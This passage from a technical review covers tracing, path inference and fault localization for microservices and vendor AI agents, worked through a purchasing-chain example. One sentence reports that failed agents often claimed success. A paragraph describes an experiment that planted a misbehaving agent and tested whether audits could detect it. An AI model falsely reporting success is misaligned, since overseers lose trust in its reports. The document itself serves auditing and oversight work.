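Researchers disagree about what is missing from agent traces. Sharma and Shah (2026) argue in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that a trace can contain every call and still not show which actions an agent took under which delegation. They propose that each request carry, along with the trace context, an identifier for the delegation, a link to the delegation above it, and the user's original aim. An agent that delegates a job could pass on no more authority than it had received.

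Suppose the employee's request was "one replacement seal for pump 4, up to €200". Under AOS, that aim would reach Y along with the part number. Y's agent might then notice that the part doesn't fit the pump. If it didn't, an engineer reading Y's spans later could see that the order matched the part number but not the aim, which would point to a fault before Y. Kube Agentic Networking's more modest plan is to pass on the identity of the user who delegated the authority, in a header for extra labelled values.

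AOS is a draft architecture, and Sharma and Shah present no measurements of its performance. It would require every vendor in the chain to pass on the new fields unchanged. The manufacturer would also have to reveal its goal to each vendor, and it might not want X to know which machines are breaking down.

Wong and Chen raise a different problem in *ExecWeave* (2026). They accept that a span can hold almost any fact a programmer wants to put in it, but argue that spans lack "observation independence" because the agent's software records its own activity. A logged command does not prove that the computer ran it, and if a tool opens a file or contacts another server, there may be no span for that. Adding delegation fields would not help with this, because the same software would fill them in.

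Spans are still better evidence than an agent's own account of its work. Advani found that agents that had failed often reported success, but a span usually comes from ordinary program code that runs whenever the agent calls a tool, whatever the model later writes about it. Across a company boundary, however, X controls both the spans and the agent's account, so if X and the manufacturer are arguing over who should pay for the wrong seal, X decides which spans to hand over.

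Wong and Chen's system, ExecWeave, keeps one set of records from the agent's software and another from the computer's operating system, and tries to match them. The operating system logs the programs that start, the files that change and the network connections that open. When the agent reports a command, an optional component looks for a program that started at about the right time with a matching name and arguments. It links the two only if it finds exactly one candidate, and labels the link as an inference. Otherwise it leaves a gap, because Wong and Chen consider a wrong attribution potentially more damaging than an admitted gap.

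In tests on Linux, the component correctly refused to choose when two matching programs were visible. But when the operating-system record had missed the right program and one wrong candidate remained, the component could link to that candidate. Such gaps occur because the portable version of ExecWeave checks the machine at intervals and can miss a program that starts and ends between two checks. It also increased the median running time of three test workloads by between 62% and 409%.

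ExecWeave can't see inside the vendor's systems either, because it observes only the machine it runs on, and X's agent runs on X's machines. Wong and Chen list remote execution among the limits that a record should state openly, so that nobody mistakes missing evidence for evidence that nothing happened. The manufacturer could use ExecWeave to check its own assistant. To check X's agent the same way, it would need X, or an auditor X admits, to run the collector and share the results.

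The two proposals are compatible, and Wong and Chen treat spans as a complement to their operating-system records. Delegation fields would help establish on whose authority Y placed the order, while independent records would help establish that Y placed it. The manufacturer already has some independent records of Y's order, since the payment company knows the amount and the supplier knows which part it shipped. X's agent only supplied an answer, so it may have left no record outside X except in the logs of whatever catalogue it consulted.

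An experiment by Liu, Gai and colleagues suggests that linked records could make a misbehaving agent much easier to identify. In *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), they planted one in a group of agents and tested whether an audit could find it, using a measure that penalises both misses and false identifications. The audit scored 29.7% with only the logs that A2A and two other protocols normally produce, and 95.5% with records that traced each message from one agent to the next and on to its effect. The researchers ran all the agents themselves, so they had access that the manufacturer would have to negotiate.

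Outside records also have to be matched to the right request. The supplier's invoice will not contain the manufacturer's trace identifier, but it will probably contain an order number. Acharya proposes using business identifiers like this when the trace context gets lost between companies, and statistical matching when those identifiers are missing too. In a simulation, this approach kept cost coverage above 99% even when no trace context survived. But the data were synthetic, and the method mainly assigns model calls that a company has logged at its own gateway. It could connect the invoice to span 5 but could not show what X's agent did during span 4.

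## Inferring the path when a component reports nothing

A component that emits no spans still sends and receives messages, and anyone who can watch the network can log when each message passes and which machines it connects. Since at least 2003, researchers have tried to reconstruct request paths from such logs. Dapper's designers preferred explicit identifiers, but inference doesn't require the component's developer to cooperate.

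The early work had a commercial motive. *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes* (Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues, 2003) describes companies that buy a system built from several vendors' software, usually without the source code. Each vendor supports its own component but not necessarily the combination, so nobody may know why the system is slow. The manufacturer in the purchasing case has a similar problem, except that it doesn't run X's software on its own network.

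### Two requests and two calls

Suppose a service receives requests at 0 and 5 milliseconds and sends calls to a database at 7 and 9 milliseconds. Each request causes one call, and the log contains only these four times. Two pairings are possible:

| Pairing | Delay of first request | Delay of second request | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 7 ms | 4 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Crossed | 9 ms | 2 ms | 5.5 ms |

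The service may have finished the second request first, so we can't tell from the times alone which request led to the call at 7 milliseconds. The call is ambiguous because the two requests overlap. If the second request had arrived at 8 milliseconds, the call could only have come from the first.

An engineer who knows how long the service usually takes can infer the pairing more reliably. Suppose the service's delays follow a bell curve with an average of 5 milliseconds and a standard deviation, σ, of 2. The likelihood of a pairing is then proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of the squared differences between its delays and the average. S is 2² + 1² = 5 for the pairing in order and 4² + 3² = 25 for the crossed one, so the pairing in order is about 12 times as likely (exp(20/8)). If both pairings were equally probable beforehand, the pairing in order has a 92% chance of being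 right.

That chance depends heavily on how much the delays vary:

| Standard deviation | Chance that the pairing in order is right |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | over 99.9% |
| 2 ms | 92% |
| 4 ms | 65% |
| 20 ms | 51% |

The shape of the distribution of response times matters too. If the service takes about 2 milliseconds for simple requests and 9 for complicated ones, the crossed pairing is the better guess.

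### Learning the delays from the log

Aguilera and colleagues did not assume that anyone knew the delays in advance. They developed two algorithms that learn them from the log.

The nesting algorithm works on systems in which every call gets a reply, and it starts by matching each call with its reply. If A calls B, and B calls C and gets a reply before replying to A, then the call from A to B contains the call from B to C in time and may have caused it. When several calls contain the same call, the algorithm divides one vote equally among the possible parents and records each share under the delay it implies. If both database calls in the example fell inside both requests, delays of 2, 4, 7 and 9 milliseconds would get half a vote each. These votes alone don't identify the right parents, but over thousands of requests, votes from correct pairings accumulate around the true delay while votes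 from wrong pairings spread across many delays. For each call, the algorithm then picks the parent with the best-supported delay, penalizing parents that already have another call at the same time. Finally, it joins the pairs into paths and counts how often each path occurs.

The convolution algorithm needs no replies, so it also works on systems such as email. It counts the messages entering and leaving a component in each short interval and treats the counts as two signals. It then slides one signal along the other and measures how well they match at each shift *d*:

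C(*d*) = Σ in(*t*) × out(*t* + *d*), summed over all times *t*

If the component usually sends a message 6 milliseconds after receiving one, C has a spike at 6. The signals are the square roots of the counts, which stops busy intervals from dominating the result. This method finds common patterns but misses rare ones. It is also slow. On a log of about 200,000 messages, it used nearly two hours of processor time, while the nesting algorithm needed about two seconds on a faster machine.

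Aguilera and colleagues could not get logs from a heavily used commercial system, so many of their tests used simulated logs. In a simulated web application, they added a 200-millisecond delay at one server. Both algorithms put the delay in the right place, and the convolution algorithm measured it as 200 milliseconds and the nesting algorithm as 184.

They also tested the convolution algorithm on the headers of 11,683 real emails, which list the servers each message passed through. The algorithm missed no frequent path, but between 21% and 29% of the paths it inferred were false. Almost all the false paths were rare, and ignoring paths with fewer than 100 messages eliminated them at all but the coarsest time setting.

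The nesting algorithm generally produced more false paths as more requests overlapped and as delays varied more. Losing less than about 1% of the messages had no effect, and the results became bad only when more than about 10% were lost.

### Tracing across the internet

Both algorithms had trouble with systems spread over long distances, where the network causes much of the delay and clocks disagree. Reynolds, Wiener and colleagues (2006) tackled this in *WAP5* using PlanetLab, a network of research computers around the world whose clocks sometimes differed by hours. They installed a small library on each machine that logged the time of every message sent or received, but not its contents. A component's delay is the difference between two readings of the same clock, so disagreement between machines' clocks doesn't affect it.

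WAP5 gives each possible cause of a message a probability. It assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, so shorter delays are always more likely than longer ones. It estimates the average delay by measuring the time between each call and the most recent message before it. In the example, those delays are 2 and 4 milliseconds, so the estimate is 3. WAP5 would then attribute each database call to the second request with a probability of about 80%, and to the first with 15%. Because it allows one message to cause several others, it would probably assign both calls to the second request. Reynolds and colleagues acknowledge that when many requests overlap, the most recent message may not be the true cause.

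Reynolds and colleagues tested WAP5 on two services that store copies of web pages near their users. One log contained 4.7 million messages from 115 machines over an hour. The inferred paths matched the published descriptions of both services, but the researchers did not measure what share of individual paths was correct.

WAP5 could not see inside machines that lacked the library. An untraced web server accounted for 321 milliseconds in one path, and another accounted for 28 in a similar path, but WAP5 could not separate server time from network time in either figure. To avoid inventing links, it assumed that a message from an untraced machine could only be a response to the machine that received it. The manufacturer would have similarly limited information about X.

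### Systems that need no changes to the application

Newer tools collect more than message times. *Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that, like ExecWeave, gets its evidence from the operating system. DeepFlow runs small monitoring programs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and logs when an application sends or receives data. It matches the two ends of a message by its TCP sequence number, a counter that stays the same as data crosses the network.

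Inside a service, DeepFlow relies mainly on threads. If a thread receives a request and then makes a call, DeepFlow links the two. In the example, if the thread that received the request at 0 milliseconds also sent the call at 9, the crossed pairing is right and no statistics are needed. The rule fails when one thread hands a request to another or works on several requests at once, and DeepFlow does not handle message queues.

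DeepFlow reduced the throughput of two test applications by up to 7%. Shen and colleagues report that it helped more than 26 companies find 71 critical performance problems. One customer had spent a day looking for the cause of a timeout and found it within 15 minutes of installing DeepFlow. They evaluated speed and time saved, but not the share of paths that DeepFlow reconstructed correctly.

Ashok, Harsh and colleagues (2024), in *TraceWeaver*, returned to message times and did measure accuracy. TraceWeaver also needs the call graph, meaning which other services each service calls and in what order. Engineers can learn this by replaying requests one at a time in a test environment, where nothing overlaps. TraceWeaver then works through each service separately:

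1. It lists the calls that each request could have caused. A call must start after the request arrives, end before the reply leaves and fit the known order.
2. It estimates the usual delays. The average requires no pairing, because it equals the average departure time minus the average arrival time. In the example that is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 milliseconds, whichever pairing is right.
3. It scores the possible pairings against those delays and chooses the best combination for a whole batch of requests, so that no call has two parents.
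4. It re-estimates the delays from the chosen pairs and repeats the process. From the second round on, it can combine several bell curves, which suits a service with both fast and slow kinds of request.

On benchmark applications, including a hotel-booking site and a film-review site, TraceWeaver reconstructed 93% of traces correctly, compared with 70% for the best alternative. Ashok and colleagues checked the results against traces from a conventional tracing tool. They also tested their own version of DeepFlow's thread rule, which was about 80% accurate under light load but quickly became less accurate as the load rose. For several applications they lacked the thread identifiers the rule needs, so this is not a fair test of DeepFlow in the conditions it was designed for.

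Ashok and colleagues then used Alibaba's production data. Alibaba had kept only 0.5% of its traces, so the remaining requests hardly overlapped and were easy to separate. To make the test harder, they shortened the gaps between requests by factors of up to 15,000 while leaving the delays inside each service unchanged. Every method became less accurate as the overlap grew. The researchers report accuracy of 80% to 99% for TraceWeaver under variable, high loads.

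Accuracy at this level is good enough for many questions about groups of requests. In one test, the researchers slowed two of the hotel site's services for a random 10% of requests, and TraceWeaver's traces of the slowest 2% of requests correctly pointed to both. A few wrong traces hardly affect such a result. But an engineer investigating a single request may be looking at a wrong trace, since at 93% accuracy about one in 14 is wrong.

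More recent papers focus on overlapping requests and on processing that moves between threads. *FlowScope* (2026) reports that existing tools frequently distort traces in these conditions, and *CrossTrace* (2025) also tries to link spans across threads. *ChainScope* (Hong, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) partly returns to Dapper's approach. Its kernel component writes a trace identifier into network packet headers, so the identifier travels between services without any change to the application. ChainScope still has to infer which outgoing call belongs to which request inside each service. The paper reports up to 2.2 times the accuracy of existing tools of this kind in complex cases.

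### Applying the methods to X's agent

To infer a path through a component from message times, an engineer needs to see the messages on both sides of it. The manufacturer can already match its request to X's answer by the task identifier, but it cannot see the calls X makes in between. In the example, its log has the arrivals at 0 and 5 but not the departures at 7 and 9, so no algorithm can match the requests to those calls.

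DeepFlow can trace software without its source code, but it must be installed on the machines that run the software. A hosting company can use it to trace games from outside studios because it runs those games on its own machines. The manufacturer could likewise trace X's agent if X sold a version for customers to run themselves. ChainScope also needs a monitoring program on every server.

The catalogue's owner might agree to share the times of X's lookups. The manufacturer would then know the times of some departures from X but not of most arrivals, because X's other customers also send it requests. A lookup two seconds after the manufacturer's request might have been made for any of those customers.

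The methods also need many requests to learn the usual delays. The convolution algorithm needs at least hundreds of messages, which a manufacturer placing a few hundred orders a day could collect fairly soon. Pairing X's calls is easier when requests don't overlap, but the manufacturer's light traffic wouldn't ensure that, because X would be handling all its customers' requests at once.

Stable delays are probably the hardest condition for an agent to meet. X's agent might find a common seal in a few seconds but take several minutes to find an obsolete pump. If the times in the example were in seconds and the standard deviation were 20 seconds, the evidence would favour the in-order pairing by only 51% to 49%. TraceWeaver also needs a predictable call graph. Ashok and colleagues say it cannot handle services that choose which calls to make through their own processing of a request's contents,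 as an agent that plans its own steps does.

The manufacturer can still use these methods on its own side. If the assistant handles several purchases at once and loses the trace context, DeepFlow or TraceWeaver might match each call to X to the right employee's request. The part number is probably better evidence than timing for linking X's answer to the order sent to Y, because few other purchases will contain it. Ashok and colleagues suggest using similarities in request contents as a future improvement to TraceWeaver.

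### A path is not an explanation

Aguilera and colleagues say they did not design their tools to check whether a system behaves correctly or to find the causes of faulty behaviour. The tools look for delays, and the wrong seal involved none. WAP5 similarly cannot detect a connection between a request's path and the contents of its messages.

Even if the manufacturer recovered the complete path through X's agent, the path might not identify the fault. If the agent never contacted a catalogue, that would be a strong clue, because the part number must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the language model's memory. But if the path showed a single catalogue lookup of normal length, the catalogue might have been out of date, or the agent might have misread a correct entry. Both faults would produce the same messages at the same times, so an engineer would have to read the catalogue entry to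 tell them apart.

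## Locating a fault by comparing normal and failed runs

An engineer often can't explain a failure from a single request's path, even when the trace is complete. With many paths, the engineer can compare failed requests with normal ones. If most of the failed requests used service E and most of the normal ones did not, E is a good place to start looking, even for somebody who has never read its code. Several localization methods use this comparison, and some first work out which services affected each request's total time.

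### The critical path

*Spanergy* (2026), a paper on measuring the energy use of microservices, divides spans into fragments and defines the latency-critical path as a chain of them. If any fragment on the chain finishes earlier, the whole request finishes earlier by the same amount. Suppose the slow request through the five services produced these spans, with times in milliseconds after the request reached A:

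| Service | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 880 | 850 |
| D | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| E | 75 | 865 | 790 |

The usual algorithm starts at the end of A's span and works backwards:

1. Of the services A called, C finished last, at 880. The final 20 milliseconds are A's own.
2. Of the services C called, E finished last, at 865. The final 15 milliseconds of C's span are C's own.
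3. E called nothing, so all 790 milliseconds of its span are on the path.
4. The algorithm then looks for another call by C that ended before E started. D ended at 70, so its 35 milliseconds are on the path too. The gaps of 5 milliseconds before and after D belong to C.
5. Finally it looks for a call by A that ended before C started. B was still running at that point, so it is not on the path, and the first 30 milliseconds belong to A.

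E therefore accounts for 790 of the 900 milliseconds, A for 50, D for 35, C for 25 and B for none. A's and C's shares include the time their messages spent on the network. Doubling E's speed would cut the user's wait by 395 milliseconds, while making B instantaneous would not shorten it at all.

D's place on the path is less certain. The algorithm assumes that E started after D because C needed D's answer first. If C would have called E at 75 milliseconds anyway, a faster D would save no time. Traces often don't record such dependencies, as Huye and colleagues found at Meta. Spans can also appear in the wrong order if the machines' clocks disagree.

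Large companies use critical-path analysis routinely. *CRISP* (Chabbi, Zhang and Ramanathan, 2021) describes a tool that computes critical paths for Uber, which has a few thousand microservices. *Distributed Latency Profiling through Critical Path Tracing* (Eaton, Stewart and colleagues) reports that hundreds of Google services have a similar tool switched on.

The critical path shows where the time went but not whether that was unusual, since E might always take 790 milliseconds. To find out, an engineer needs to compare the request with normal requests of the same type. *Trace-based Multi-Dimensional Root Cause Localization of Performance Issues in Microservice Systems* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents TraceContrast, which groups traces whose critical paths contain the same operations. It then marks a trace as abnormal if its total time exceeds the group's normal average by more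 than three standard deviations. If a group normally averages 20 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 2, any trace over 26 milliseconds is abnormal.

None of this would help with the wrong seal, because that purchase was not late.

### Spectrum-based localization

A more general method, spectrum-based localization, comes from software testing. Programmers run a set of tests, record which parts of the program each test used, and suspect the parts used more often in failed tests than in successful ones. In a microservice application, requests take the place of tests, and services the place of program parts.

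Several formulas turn the counts into a score. A common one is the Ochiai score:

score = failed requests that used the service ÷ √(all failed requests × all requests that used the service)

Suppose an application handles 1,000 requests, of which 50 fail. Not every request needs every service:

| Service | Failed requests (of 50) | Normal requests (of 950) | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 45 | 55 | 0.64 |
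| C | 48 | 352 | 0.34 |
| A | 50 | 950 | 0.22 |

E's score is 45 ÷ √(50 × 100), or 0.64. A is the front end and took part in all 50 failures, so a simple count of failures would put it first. But it also took part in every normal request, so its score is only 50 ÷ √(50 × 1,000), or 0.22. C scores higher than A partly because every request to E goes through C.

These scores only rank the services; they are not probabilities. A service scores 1 if it took part in every failed request and no normal one. Two services that always appear together get the same score. If E always queries a database that no other service uses, the method can narrow the search to E and the database but can't distinguish between them.

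In the example, the five requests that failed without using E may have had a different fault, or E's fault may have affected them too. Zhang and colleagues note that a slow operation can delay other requests to the same service, even if those requests never use the operation. Earlier methods assumed that every abnormal trace passed through the root cause. TraceContrast instead groups identical critical paths, this time also matching details such as the service version, and treats a path as abnormal only if at least 70% of its traces are abnormal.

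The comparison also depends on which traces the company kept. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) cites research in which up to 27% of engineers' searches for a trace failed because the system had discarded it. A sampling rule that keeps mostly errors would leave few normal traces to compare with the failed ones.

### MicroRank and TraceRCA

Plain spectrum-based localization gives every trace the same weight, even though a slow request that used three services narrows the search more than one that used 30. *MicroRank* (2021) describes a system that weights the evidence with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. The system applies PageRank to a network that connects traces with the parts of the application they passed through.

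MicroRank starts when a monitor detects that the application has slowed down. According to the 2024 survey *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems*, MicroRank calculates an expected response time for each trace and labels the trace abnormal if it took longer. It runs PageRank separately on the normal and abnormal traces, then uses the results as weights in the spectrum formula to produce a ranked list of suspects. In its developers' tests on an open-source application and a production system, MicroRank's recall, the share of root causes it found, was 6% to 22% higher than that of earlier methods. The developers also report good results when two faults occurred at once.

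TraceRCA finds sets of services that occur together in many abnormal traces. It uses frequent itemset mining, a technique best known for finding products that shoppers tend to buy together.

This helps when a fault appears only in a combination. Suppose D and E each took part in 45 of the 50 failed requests and 255 normal ones, but only 15 normal requests used both, while all 45 of the failed ones did. For each set, TraceRCA considers two proportions:

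| Set | Share of failed requests that used it | Share of its requests that failed | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90% | 15% | 0.15 |
| E | 90% | 15% | 0.15 |
| D and E together | 90% | 75% | 0.69 |

The Jaccard index combines the two. Its standard form divides the number of failed requests that used the set by the number of requests that failed or used the set, which is 45 ÷ 65 for the pair. The pair stands out, although neither service does alone. TraceRCA then calculates a second score within the set to narrow the list of suspected services.

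Both methods reduce each trace to a list of services and a label, normal or abnormal. The survey criticises spectrum analysis for ignoring the services' own response times and status codes, which might show directly that E was slow.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods, along with CRISP and TraceContrast, on Train Ticket, an open-source booking application with 47 services. They ran 90 copies of these services and introduced 175 faults one at a time, for six minutes each, collecting 4.3 million traces. A method had to name all the faulty copies to score a hit:

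| Method | Correct in first place | Correct in the top five | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 33% | 47% | 9 seconds |
| MicroRank | 27% | 59% | 251 seconds |
| TraceRCA | 42% | 46% | 43 seconds |
| TraceContrast | 63% | 83% | 210 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues think MicroRank and TraceRCA did worse because they count every service in a trace, including those that ran in parallel and did not affect the total time. CRISP uses the critical path but identifies only the last abnormal span on it as the cause, so it does poorly when several copies are faulty. TraceContrast mines critical paths for patterns that are common in abnormal paths and rare in normal ones, such as "service A calls version 1 of service B", and ranks them by Ochiai score.

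These results come from TraceContrast's own developers, and every fault was a delay of some kind. An independent test suggests that accuracy also depends heavily on the application. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) found that TraceRCA ranked the right service first in 10% of cases on one application and 53% on another. MicroRank's figures were 0% and 12%. All four figures count crashes as misses.

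### When every agent takes part in every run

The purchasing chain has four components, namely the assistant, X's agent, Y's agent and the payment service. Suppose the manufacturer looks at ten purchases and finds that four of them brought the wrong part. Every component took part in all ten, so each has the same Ochiai score:

4 ÷ √(4 × 10) = 0.63

The method can't separate the four components, because any component that takes part in every run scores the square root of the failure rate. More purchases wouldn't help, since all four would still score 0.63 with 400 failures in 1,000 purchases.

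The manufacturer could instead compare details that vary between purchases. TraceContrast compares details such as a service's version or the size of a request, and some of these are available for a vendor agent. For example, X's agent card must state a version. Suppose the manufacturer saved the card at each purchase, and five of the ten purchases used version 2.1, including all four failures. Version 2.1 would score 4 ÷ √(4 × 5), or 0.89, well above the agents' 0.63.

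That is a useful clue, but ten purchases is a small sample. If the version were unrelated to the failures, all four failures would still fall among those five purchases about 2.4% of the time (5 of the 210 ways to choose four purchases from ten). An engineer who checked 20 unrelated details, each shared by five of the ten purchases, would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one such false pattern.

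### Repeating one task 20 times

Agents can also take different actions from one run to the next, even when the same agents take part. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, use this variation in a method named FAMAS. It starts from one failed run and works as follows:

1. FAMAS runs the same task 20 more times and saves the complete logs. Some of these runs may succeed.
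2. A language model converts each log into a list of steps. Each step consists of an agent, its action and the resulting state, such as a web agent, a search and the page it returned.
3. The model groups steps that mean the same thing in different words, so that FAMAS can count them.
4. FAMAS scores every step of the original failed run and names the one with the highest score.

In one example, a group of agents had to find a figure in a university paper about whether Hiccup, from *How to Train Your Dragon*, could supply enough fish for a dragon's diet. One agent searched with an inaccurate description at step 3 and did so again at step 21. Failed runs often contained this kind of search, while successful runs usually contained a better one. A language model given only the original log instead attributed the failure to a step that had produced a "file not found" message.

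The formula for the score is:

score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

- K is the average of two shares: the share of failed runs that contain the step, and the share of runs containing the step that failed.
- β is the step's share of all the actions the agent took across the runs.
- γ is the share of the agent's runs that contain the step.
- α is 1 if the step occurs once in the original failed run, and higher if the agent repeated it.

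FAMAS also gives a run less weight in K the more often the step occurs in it. A run counts fully if the step occurs once, as 0.9 of a run if it occurs twice, as 0.81 if it occurs three times, and so on. The same constant, λ = 0.9, determines α. For a step that occurs *f* times, α equals 1 + ln(*f*) ÷ ln(1/λ), which is about 7.6 when *f* is 2.

A made-up case shows how these factors interact. Suppose the manufacturer had full access to X's agent and ran the seal purchase 21 times in a test environment, with nine failures. Each agent took three actions per run, and no action occurred twice in a run:

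| Step | Failed runs (of 9) | Successful runs (of 12) | K | β | γ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's agent reads an old catalogue | 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 1.45 |
| The assistant plans the purchase | 9 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

K correctly ranks the old catalogue first. The full score ranks the planning step first, although the assistant also planned every successful purchase. This happens because β and γ raise the scores of steps an agent takes all the time. If X's agent had read the old catalogue twice in the original run, α would have raised that step's score to about 11. FAMAS therefore measures repetition as well as the contrast between failed and successful runs.

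Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a set of real logs from 184 failed runs of 127 agent systems, in which human experts had marked the agent and step at fault. FAMAS named the right agent in 106 cases (57.6%) and the right step in 54 (29.3%), compared with 23.7% and 14.4% for random choice. Removing either β or γ lowered the number of correct steps to 51, and removing the adjustments for repetition lowered it to 43.

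Replacing the whole formula with the Ochiai score identified the correct agent in 54.4% of cases and the correct step in 21.7%. The best results from asking a language model to read a single log were similar, at 54.6% and 19.7%, but they came from GPT-4o, which is now old. FAMAS's advantage is therefore small for agents and larger for steps, and it still identifies the wrong step in about seven cases out of ten.

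Each diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, most of it spent repeating the task and processing the logs. Fewer repetitions would save time but modestly reduce accuracy. With five repetitions instead of 20, FAMAS found the right agent in about 100 cases and the right step in 46. It did best on logs of medium length, from 12 to 37 steps. Shorter logs contained little to compare, and longer ones had more irrelevant steps.

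### What FAMAS would lack at a vendor's agent

Ge and colleagues rebuilt the agent systems from the benchmark's descriptions and ran them on their own computer, so they had complete logs. The manufacturer would have complete logs only for its assistant. For X's agent, it could record a single step per run, with the agent's name, the action "answered" and the part number as the resulting state. That record would leave out the search terms, the catalogue and any agent X passed the job to.

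FAMAS might still point to X. If X returned the wrong part number in most of the failed runs and the right one in the successful runs, the wrong number would get a high value of K. But FAMAS could not show that the old catalogue was the reason, because every action inside X's agent would be part of one step.

Even the evidence against X would be uncertain, because the assistant might have left out the pump's serial number in exactly the runs where X gave the wrong answer. The incomplete question and the wrong answer would then have the same K. The manufacturer should therefore record the assistant's question as a separate step, so that an engineer can at least see that both have the same K.

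The manufacturer could avoid buying 20 more seals by repeating only the question to X, but X may charge for each answer and may change its agent between runs.

### What the comparison needs

All these methods require each run to be labelled as normal or failed. For delays, a threshold can label thousands of requests automatically. For the wrong seal, somebody has to open the box or check the part number against the pump's manual. FAMAS also needs a label for each of its 20 repetitions, and the benchmark avoids this kind of checking by using tasks with known answers.

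The labels don't have to be complete, as long as the gaps are random. Suppose monitoring had detected only ten of the 50 failures in the earlier example, nine of them in requests that used E, and labelled the rest as normal. E's score would fall from 0.64 to 0.28 and A's from 0.22 to 0.10, so E would still come first. The ranking can be wrong if an alarm detects only some types of failure. If Y's mistakes usually produce an error code and X's never do, the labelled failures will point to Y however often X is wrong.

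The runs also have to be comparable. If the manufacturer sends questions about obsolete pumps to one research vendor and easy questions to another, the first will appear in more failures even if its agent is better. To make runs comparable, TraceContrast groups requests with the same critical path, and FAMAS repeats one task exactly. The manufacturer could group ordinary purchases by type of pump, but each group would contain fewer failures. At 300 orders a day and a hypothetical error rate of 1%, all the groups together would have three failures a day.

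Finally, the runs have to differ in some way, such as in the services involved, the version of an agent or the actions it takes. If every repetition fails, there is no successful run to compare with the failed ones. Ge and colleagues give this as the main reason one version of FAMAS, using the Tarantula formula, found the right agent in only 2.7% of cases.

The methods work even when a component behaves differently from run to run, and FAMAS depends on that variation. If the purchasing chain were deterministic, all 20 repetitions would order the same wrong seal through the same steps, and every step would have the same Ochiai score of 1.

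## Locating a fault with a causal graph

Comparing runs helps only if the runs differ, but many faults slow down every request at once. In those cases, engineers can look at how one service's measurements influence another's. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference-Based Root Cause Analysis for Online Service Systems with Intervention Recognition*, use the term "anomaly storm" for the many alarms that a single fault can set off. An engineer can use a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, to check whether each alarm was caused by something elsewhere.

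Take an application in which A calls B and B calls C. Each service's response time includes its wait for the service it calls, plus some work of its own. B's own work normally takes *b* = 30 milliseconds and A's takes *a* = 20:

| Service | Rule | Normal | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C = 50 | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| B | B = C + *b* | 80 ms | 280 ms |
| A | A = B + *a* | 100 ms | 300 ms |

In the incident, A and B are both 200 milliseconds late and both raise an alarm. Subtracting the time each spent waiting for other services shows that B's own work took 280 − 50 = 230 milliseconds, while A's took 300 − 280 = 20, the same as always. If *b* returned to 30, A's response time would return to 100. B is therefore at fault, and A's alarm is a consequence of B's delay.

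A complete trace would also show this. Causal methods are meant for harder cases, where engineers have only metrics, or where one metric affects another in a way that a simple sum can't describe. For example, a busy processor lengthens response times.

### Arrows from the call graph

Engineers can get a causal graph of response times by reversing the arrows of the call graph, because when service A calls service B, B's response time affects A's. *Sage* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2021) builds its graph this way from traces.

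Other metrics need other arrows. If A receives more requests, it makes more calls to B, so influence on traffic runs from caller to callee. Li and colleagues' method, CIRCA, sorts metrics into four kinds: traffic, response time, errors and resource use. Within a service, it assumes that traffic influences the other three, that resource use influences response time, and that all three influence errors. Between services, it adds three rules:

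- The caller's traffic influences the callee's traffic.
- The callee's response time influences the caller's.
- The callee's output influences the caller's.

Li and colleagues applied these rules to Oracle databases at a large bank. They took the call graph from Oracle's published documentation and assigned 197 metrics to the four kinds by hand, which gave a graph of 2,641 arrows.

The rules can be wrong. Ikram, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) object in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices through Causal Discovery* that a callee's load delays its caller only if the caller waits for the reply. Call graphs also omit influence between services that share a machine but never call each other. Some companies have no usable call graph, and many diagnostic methods cannot work without one, as Pham (2026) notes in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*.

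### Arrows from the metrics

The alternative is causal discovery, inferring the arrows from the measurements. Most such methods for microservices use the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter and Clark. It starts by linking every pair of variables and then removes links that the data don't support.

Three variables are enough to show how. Suppose that C's response time now varies too, and that C, *b* and *a* vary independently and by equal amounts. PC first checks whether each pair of response times is correlated. It then checks whether the correlation survives when the third variable is held fixed, for example by comparing only moments at which B took the same time:

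| Pair | Correlation | Correlation with the third held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| C and B | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| B and A | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| C and A | 0.58 | 0 |

The response times of C and A rise and fall together, but only because of B. Once we know B's response time, C's adds no information about A's. PC therefore removes the link between C and A and keeps the other two.

Gan and colleagues checked this property in a chain of ten microservices. The response times of services two steps apart were related, but not once the response time of the service between them was known.

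PC then tries to turn the links into arrows. Three graphs fit the table equally well: C → B → A, the same chain reversed, and B influencing both of the others. PC can rule out only the graph in which C and A both influence B, because C and A would then have been uncorrelated before controlling for B. So PC can find the links from the data, but somebody who knows that A calls B has to supply their direction. *CausalRCA* (Xin, Chen and Zhao, 2022) lists such ambiguous arrows as a usual limitation of PC.

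Another problem is that the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of metrics. Pham and colleagues found that all the common discovery methods had difficulty with large graphs and with the direction of arrows. Some alternatives make different assumptions. FCI, a relative of PC, allows for hidden variables that influence two measured ones. Granger methods draw an arrow from one metric to another if the first helps predict the second's future values. LiNGAM assumes that every influence is linear and that the random variation does not follow a bell curve.

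### Walking through the graph

Engineers also need a rule for picking the likely cause from the graph. Several methods use a random walk, in which a program moves from metric to metric along the links and counts its visits to each. It is more likely to move to metrics that correlate strongly with the failing one, and it treats the most visited metric as the most likely cause.

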